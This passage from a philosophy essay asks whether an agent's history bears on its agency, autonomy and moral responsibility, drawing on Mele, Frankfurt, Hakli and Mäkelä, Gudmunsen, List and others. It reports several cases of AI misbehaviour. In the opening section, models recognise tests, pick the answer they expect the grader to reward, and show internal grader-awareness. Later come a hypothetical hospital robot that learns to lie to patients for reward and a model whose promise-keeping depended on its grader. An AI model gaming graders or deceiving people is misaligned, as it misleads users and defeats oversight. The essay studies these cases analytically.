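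Real tests cover only some situations, however, and an observer may need the history to interpret them. Suppose a robot finds its way around a blocked doorway. That is good evidence of a goal if doorways were always open during its training, and weaker evidence if engineers drilled it on blocked ones. The observer can ignore the history only once the test goes beyond anything the robot practised, and needs to know some of the history to tell when that has happened. Some systems can also recognise a test. Højmark and colleagues describe models that decided the choice between the grader's preference and the users' preference was a trap, and picked the users' preference because they thought the test rewarded it. This is one reason the researchers changed the models' beliefs through training instead of stating the grader's preferences in the prompt.

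Looking inside the system can avoid some of these problems. Højmark and colleagues describe Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of awareness of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In another model, Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's researchers found an internal representation of the grader. When they pushed the model's activity away from it, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward. Doing this to a representation that merely accompanied the behaviour wouldn't have had this effect, so the result is much better evidence of what guides the model than its training history is.

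The same kind of evidence could settle the case of the chess network. If researchers found that the network represents positions several moves ahead, compares them and picks the move that leads to the best one, it would no longer matter much that the network learned by predicting other players' moves. If they found only memorized openings and rules of thumb, its impressive play would be weaker evidence of planning than it had seemed.

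The lucky tidying robot is an extreme example. Its history gives every reason to expect it to fail, since almost any settings that an engineer typed in without knowing the right ones would leave it unable to work. But suppose someone moved the furniture, hid a sock behind a chair, and watched the robot look for the sock and carry it to the basket. If this happened in one unfamiliar room after another, it would be unreasonable to keep expecting the robot to fail because of where its settings came from.

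## Design, history and moral responsibility

Suppose the lucky tidying robot passes every test of agency, then knocks over a vase to reach a sock behind it. Passing the tests is good reason to say that the robot was trying to get the sock, but it doesn't settle whether it would make sense to blame the robot for the vase. Blame requires responsible agency, and someone can consistently hold that origin matters to responsible agency but not to minimal agency.

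We call something an agent largely to explain and predict what it does, and once we know how it works now, its past adds little to that. When we blame someone, we also make a claim about what they deserve. Two drivers might be equally drunk and drive equally badly, one because they drank a bottle of wine before setting off and the other because somebody spiked their orange juice. We could predict their driving equally well, but most people would blame only the first driver. This example doesn't settle whether history matters to blame, because someone who thinks it doesn't can answer that the first driver is to blame for drinking rather than for the driving itself.

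Philosophers disagree about whether moral responsibility is a "snapshot property", the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's term for a property that doesn't depend on how a thing came to have it.

### Ann and Beth

The philosopher Alfred Mele argued in *Autonomous Agents* (1995) that an agent's present psychology is not enough to make the agent autonomous. Hakli and Mäkelä (2016) quote his main example in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*. Ann and Beth are philosophers at the same university. Ann works twelve hours every day and enjoys almost all of it. Beth is just as talented but values many things above philosophy, for reasons she has refined over years of careful thought. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann. When persuasion fails, he secretly hires psychologists to study what drives Ann, and brainwashers to give Beth the same values and remove any that compete with them. Beth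 now works as hard as Ann and loves it. Like Ann, she approves of her values when she reflects on them.

Mele holds that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, although they are now alike in every relevant psychological respect. Autonomy here means governing oneself, which is more than engineers mean when they call a driverless car autonomous. If Mele is right, autonomy depends on an agent's past, and so does responsibility if it requires autonomy.

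Beth is still an agent in the minimal sense, so the example bears only on responsible agency.

Mele explains what is wrong with Beth's new values by saying that they are compelled. A pro-attitude is an attitude in favour of something, such as a desire or a value. Roughly, a pro-attitude is compelled in the sense that matters here if it meets two conditions:

1. The agent can't shed it. Her psychology prevents her from voluntarily doing anything that would enable her to get rid of it or greatly weaken it.
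2. She did not arrange to have it.

Beth's new values would not be compelled if she could lose her passion for work by taking a month's holiday and could bring herself to take one. Under the second condition, a value is not compelled if the person arranged to have it. A smoker who pays a hypnotist to give her a permanent disgust for cigarettes can't shed the disgust, but it can still be authentically hers because she arranged to have it.

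Mele applies the idea to agents who never had any other values. Suppose a devil creates someone who has certain values from the start and can't shed them. The devil hasn't overridden any earlier values, but Mele thinks it reasonable to call these values compelled too. This extension matters for robots, which usually have no earlier values for a designer to override.

### Why only the present might count

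Harry Frankfurt held that moral responsibility depends only on a person's present psychology. People have desires about their own desires. One addict wants the drug but wishes he didn't, while another is happy to want it. Frankfurt thought people are responsible for what they do to the extent that they identify with the motives behind it, however they came to have those motives. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, quotes him as writing that "it is what we are, rather than the history of our development, that counts". Beth identifies with her new values completely, so by this standard she is as responsible as Ann.

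*Implanted Desires, Self-Formation, and Blame* also argues that how people acquire their values is largely irrelevant to their moral responsibility. One reason to agree is that blame often responds to what an action expresses. Suppose the new Beth humiliates a student because she now despises anyone who works less than she does. The student has good reason to resent this because Beth's contempt is sincere, even though learning about the brainwashers might make the student pity her.

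Frankfurt's view is harder to accept when blame leads to punishment. If the university dismissed Beth for her cruelty, she could fairly complain that she had taken every care to become a different sort of person and that the dean had undone her efforts. A person's present psychology may be enough to make an action express who they are, but not enough to make it fair for them to suffer for it. Some of the disagreement may come from using "responsible" for both ideas.

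It is also easy to confuse whether the dean wronged Beth with whether she is responsible for what she does afterwards. The dean wronged her either way. The same distinction applies to designers. Gudmunsen discusses the philosopher Bartek Chomanski's argument that it would be manipulative to program artificial people to find their deepest fulfilment in serving humans, because the programmers would leave them only one realistic choice of career. Even if Chomanski is right about the programmers, it doesn't follow that a servant who poisoned a guest would be blameless.

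### Motives that engineers put there

People who deny that robots can be responsible usually name a capacity that robots lack, such as feeling, and engineers reply that the next robot will have it. Hakli and Mäkelä avoid this exchange by granting robots every capacity. They return to the argument in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019). It goes like this:

1. Suppose a robot has every capacity that responsibility requires, including consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect critically on its values.
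2. The robot must have some basic motive, because otherwise it would do nothing and would not even learn.
3. Engineers gave the robot its basic motives, and it can't shed them.
4. So its basic motives are compelled.
5. Agents are not responsible for actions that stem from compelled motives.
6. So the robot is not responsible for what it does.

Hakli and Mäkelä say that learning makes no difference. Suppose a hospital robot earns reward for keeping patients calm and learns that lying about their test results works well. No engineer taught it to lie, and perhaps none foresaw that it would. But engineers chose the reward that guided its learning, so on this argument the lie still stems from a compelled motive.

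This treats the reward as something the robot wants, but the robot may not want it. The reward is part of the training process, and the program that engineers rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right instead. So the third premise should be about whatever basic motives the training produced, including unintended ones. Hakli and Mäkelä can accept this change because, on Mele's view, an attitude can be compelled even if no agent caused it. Mele thinks that someone who passed through an electrical field with the same effects as brainwashing would be no better off than Beth.

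It is less clear that the robot can't shed the motives that matter. Hakli and Mäkelä imagine a man whose tyrannical father, a soldier, raises him to be a soldier too. He becomes a mercenary, grows uncomfortable with the killing and, after a crisis, becomes a peace activist. They ask whether anyone could imagine such a story about a robot. But in their first premise they grant that the robot can reflect on its values and adopt those with the best reasons behind them. And the mercenary probably kept some of his basic motives throughout. He may have given up killing because other people's suffering had always bothered him. Similarly, the hospital robot might give up lying because it also cares whether patients can trust it. The comparison makes robots look rigid because it contrasts values the man could change with motives the robot can't.

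### Motives that nobody chose

People didn't choose their basic motives either, such as hunger, dislike of pain and the desire for company, and hardly anyone could stop having them. If such motives are compelled, and people are not responsible for actions that stem from compelled motives, then people are responsible for very little.

Hakli and Mäkelä answer that only some kinds of outside influence undermine autonomy. They think engineering is more like brainwashing than like the way people normally acquire their characters. But they need to say what the relevant difference is, and it can't be that engineering involves a person with a plan, since they hold that a compelled attitude need not come from an agent. Gudmunsen makes the related complaint that they defend the view that people can be responsible even if earlier causes determine everything they do, but don't answer the objection that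 no relevant difference separates designed agents from ordinary humans.

The fifth premise also seems false. A hungry woman can buy a sandwich or snatch one from a child. She can't help being hungry, but we blame her if she snatches it, because she has other motives and can weigh them against her hunger. If the hospital robot's only basic motive is to keep patients calm, it has no motive that counts against lying. If it also cares about honesty and can weigh the two, it has much the same room to choose as she does. The difference between these robots is in how they work now, and would be the same if nobody had built them.

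Mele has another example that is closer to designing a robot. The goddess Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the state of the universe and all its laws, so she can assemble a fertilised egg that will grow into a man, Ernie, who will bring the event about. Ernie is ideally self-controlled, thinks the matter over rationally and does what he judges best. Diana never interferes with him again.

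Philosophers have drawn three different conclusions from examples like this, as Gudmunsen's survey shows:

- Frankfurt and Gary Watson hold that both Ernie and Beth can be responsible, because a designer's purpose doesn't threaten freedom any more than natural causes do.
- John Martin Fischer thinks that history matters and that brainwashing can excuse an adult, but holds that Ernie is responsible. Brainwashers can leave their victim with a way of making decisions that isn't the victim's own, whereas Ernie has only ever had one.
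- Derk Pereboom describes a man whom neuroscientists programmed at the start of his life to reason selfishly, and argues that he is not to blame for a murder he commits decades later. Pereboom uses this in an argument that nobody would be responsible in a world where earlier causes determined everything.

None of these conclusions applies only to designed agents. Even Mele suggests that people who think responsibility is compatible with determinism should accept that Ernie is responsible, since earlier causes also determine how an ordinary fertilised egg develops in a deterministic world. So Hakli and Mäkelä rely on Mele's theory for a conclusion that he doesn't think its supporters have to accept.

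To supply the missing difference, Gudmunsen's thesis proposes that an agent is not autonomous in doing something if the action's causal source is something another agent did. Roughly, an action's causal source is the earlier factor on which it most reliably depends. If you go home after work, the source is normally your decision, since you would have stayed if you had decided to stay. But the source of Ernie's action is what Diana did, since she would have made a different Ernie if she had wanted a different event. Parents who decide to have a child don't determine the child's later actions in this way.

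On this proposal, most designed systems are not autonomous, including everything engineers now build by ordinary machine learning. Gudmunsen thinks engineers might avoid the problem by letting artificial agents evolve, so that their behavior comes from selection.

The proposal has an awkward consequence, which Gudmunsen accepts. If an electrical storm gave Beth her new values, it would not make her any less autonomous, but if the dean had caused the storm, she would not be autonomous. Yet in both cases Beth has the same values and had no say in getting them. Perhaps the dean's involvement seems to excuse her because it gives us someone else to blame. But we can blame him without excusing her, just as two people who plan a burglary together can both be fully to blame.

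The proposal also probably doesn't cover everything engineers train. Suppose the hospital robot's developers tried hard to make it honest, and it learned to lie only because of the order in which it happened to meet its first patients. Then the lie doesn't depend very reliably on anything the developers did.

Gudmunsen (2025) is more permissive, arguing in *Designing responsible agents* that designed agents can be responsible on every mainstream theory of responsibility. The theories differ in how much they constrain the design. On Frankfurt's view, engineers would only have to give a robot the right present psychology. If the thesis's proposal is correct, they would also have to ensure that their own choices aren't the source of most of what the robot does, which is much harder. Origin would then affect how engineers could make a responsible robot, but wouldn't show that doing so is impossible.

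### Companies and the people in them

People make companies as well as robots, but Hakli and Mäkelä use a different argument about companies, based on Mäkelä's earlier work. The members create a group to serve a purpose of their own, which becomes the core of the group's values. They also design its decision-making procedure. The group can then act only through its members' intentional actions, and each member stays in control of their own part. So it would be unfair to hold the group responsible in its own right, and the ultimate responsibility lies with the members.

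Hakli and Mäkelä point out that this argument doesn't work for robots, because a robot can act without continuous human control once it is running, so they turn to the robot's history. Their case against group responsibility, by contrast, rests largely on who controls the group now. If it succeeds, it applies equally to a duplicate company that came together by chance.

One weakness of the argument is that members can control their own parts without anyone controlling the whole. If three directors vote separately on each condition for opening a shop, their company can open one that each of them thinks is a mistake. List discusses the 1987 sinking of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which killed almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the ferry company was sloppy at every level, but the law didn't hold anyone responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List calls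 such a shortfall a responsibility gap and thinks holding the company itself responsible could have closed it.

Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, agrees with Hakli and Mäkelä about machines but not about companies. He compares design to what the philosopher Robert Kane calls covert nonconstraining control, in which people do what they want but someone else has secretly arranged what they want. Courtenage distinguishes this from limiting someone's options. In his view, you can still be responsible if a blackmailer lets you harm either of two people and you were eager to harm one of them anyway, but not if someone has made you unable to form any other intention. He argues that design affects what a machine wants as well as what it can do.

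Companies also have designs, such as their founding documents and policies, but Courtenage thinks a company can still be morally responsible because it consists of people, and the design doesn't fix what they want. A board that comes to care about pollution can rewrite the company's aims. The manipulation is therefore only partial, and he holds that only total manipulation excuses an agent from responsibility. A machine's users and developers are not parts of it, so their freedom doesn't make the machine free.

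Mäkelä and Courtenage therefore start from the same fact, that a company acts through people with wills of their own, but reach opposite conclusions. Courtenage has the better explanation of how a company can change its aims, but he needs to say why the members' freedom makes the company responsible and not just the members. The answer could be that the company's procedures for combining its members' views can produce a decision that belongs to no member. But those procedures are part of the company's design, which he regards as the threat to its responsibility.

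Courtenage also considers a machine that rewrites its own code. He argues that it would judge any change by standards that came from its original design, so it could never step outside that design. People also seem to start out judging their upbringing by standards they got from it. If they can still come to reject much of what their parents taught them, it isn't obvious why a machine couldn't do something similar.

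Courtenage does concede that a robot with a weak design might be free enough to be responsible. Engineers might give it only the general aim of making people happy by being happy itself, and leave it to learn how. He suggests there may be a threshold below which a designer's influence no longer excuses what the machine does, but he doesn't say where it lies or how to measure it.

If there is such a threshold, a machine is excused because its design leaves it little room for choice, not because it was designed. A robot designed with a general aim might have a great deal of room. A digger wasp has very little, and we don't blame it, although nobody designed it. This counts against a reply Courtenage could make, that having little room excuses an agent only when a designer imposed the limits.

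*Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) also considers people and machines that act together, such as a doctor who relies on a diagnostic program. It denies that the machine could be partially responsible, because something that can't be a moral agent can't be partially responsible either. This principle applies only to things that can't be moral agents, so it adds no independent reason to exclude machines, and anyone who rejects the argument about compelled motives can still accept it.

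### Three conditions without a history

List defends the view that companies and AI systems could both be responsible. He proposes three conditions:

1. The agent can judge what is right and wrong, and respond appropriately to those judgments.
2. It has the information it needs to assess its choices morally, or reasonable access to that information.
3. It has the control it needs to choose between its options.

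None of List's conditions mentions where the agent came from. His example of someone who fails the second is a person who has been brainwashed or kept from learning the relevant facts. That description fits a prisoner who has heard only propaganda, but not Beth, who knows all the facts and differs only in what she values. So Beth seems to meet List's conditions for responsibility, unless the third requires that nobody else gave her the values she chooses by. People who think history matters could accept all of List's conditions and read the third that way.

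In later work on free will, List takes a different view of control. He argues that an AI system has free will if the best explanation of its behaviour treats it as an agent that chooses between alternatives and controls what it does. Its program need not contain any randomness. This view concerns how the system works now, so a chance duplicate of a free agent would also be free.

List doesn't infer that machines are responsible from the assumption that someone must be. A hurricane can do enormous damage without anyone being to blame, and that doesn't make the hurricane responsible. He also thinks the AI systems of 2021 fell well short of the first condition. Today's language models can discuss the ethics of a decision at length, but the condition also requires their moral judgments to guide what they do. The version of o3 that kept or broke its promise depending on what it had read about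 its grader would do badly on that requirement.

Even if a machine met all three conditions, the people behind it could still be at fault. List holds that people can share responsibility for what a company or a machine does if they knowingly carried it out, authorised it or designed the system. He proposes that regulators allow AI systems to make high-stakes decisions only if the systems are fit to be held responsible or their legal representatives take on the responsibility. Otherwise a firm could escape liability by handing its riskiest decisions to software.

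### Moral status

Whether a being can be responsible is a different question from whether it has moral status. A being has moral status if others have to take its interests into account for its own sake. A newborn baby has moral status but can't be to blame for anything. A company might be responsible for an oil spill even though it feels nothing and has no welfare of its own.

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky propose the principle of ontogeny non-discrimination, which holds that two beings have the same moral status if they function in the same way, have the same conscious experience, and differ only in how they came into existence. Most people already accept this for humans. A child conceived by in vitro fertilisation matters as much as any other child, however much planning went into the conception. Bostrom and Yudkowsky extend the principle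 to artificial minds.

One objection is that origin affects what we owe others. A mother has duties to her daughter that she wouldn't have to an exact duplicate with a different origin. Bostrom and Yudkowsky reply that these special duties hold between a particular parent and a particular child, and don't give the daughter a higher moral status. A stranger who found both girls drowning would have equal reason to save either. Similarly, the makers of an artificial mind might owe it more than they owe a similar mind that someone else made.

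Others might object that moral status comes from being human, which is partly a matter of ancestry, so Swampman would lack that status because he has no ancestors. But suppose you found out that an old friend had formed in a swamp the year before you met. You might wonder whether to call him human, but you would hardly conclude that it was acceptable to hurt him for fun.

The principle seems right, but it doesn't settle what agency is. Something that could feel pain but not pursue any goal would have moral status without being an agent, and a robot might pursue goals without feeling anything. The principle also applies only to beings whose experience is the same, so someone who thinks that experience requires a certain past can accept it and still deny that it ever applies to a chance duplicate. Butlin could accept the principle in full. He holds that a chance replica of a person is not an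 agent at first, but if the replica can feel pain, kicking him in his first minute would be just as wrong as kicking him a year later.
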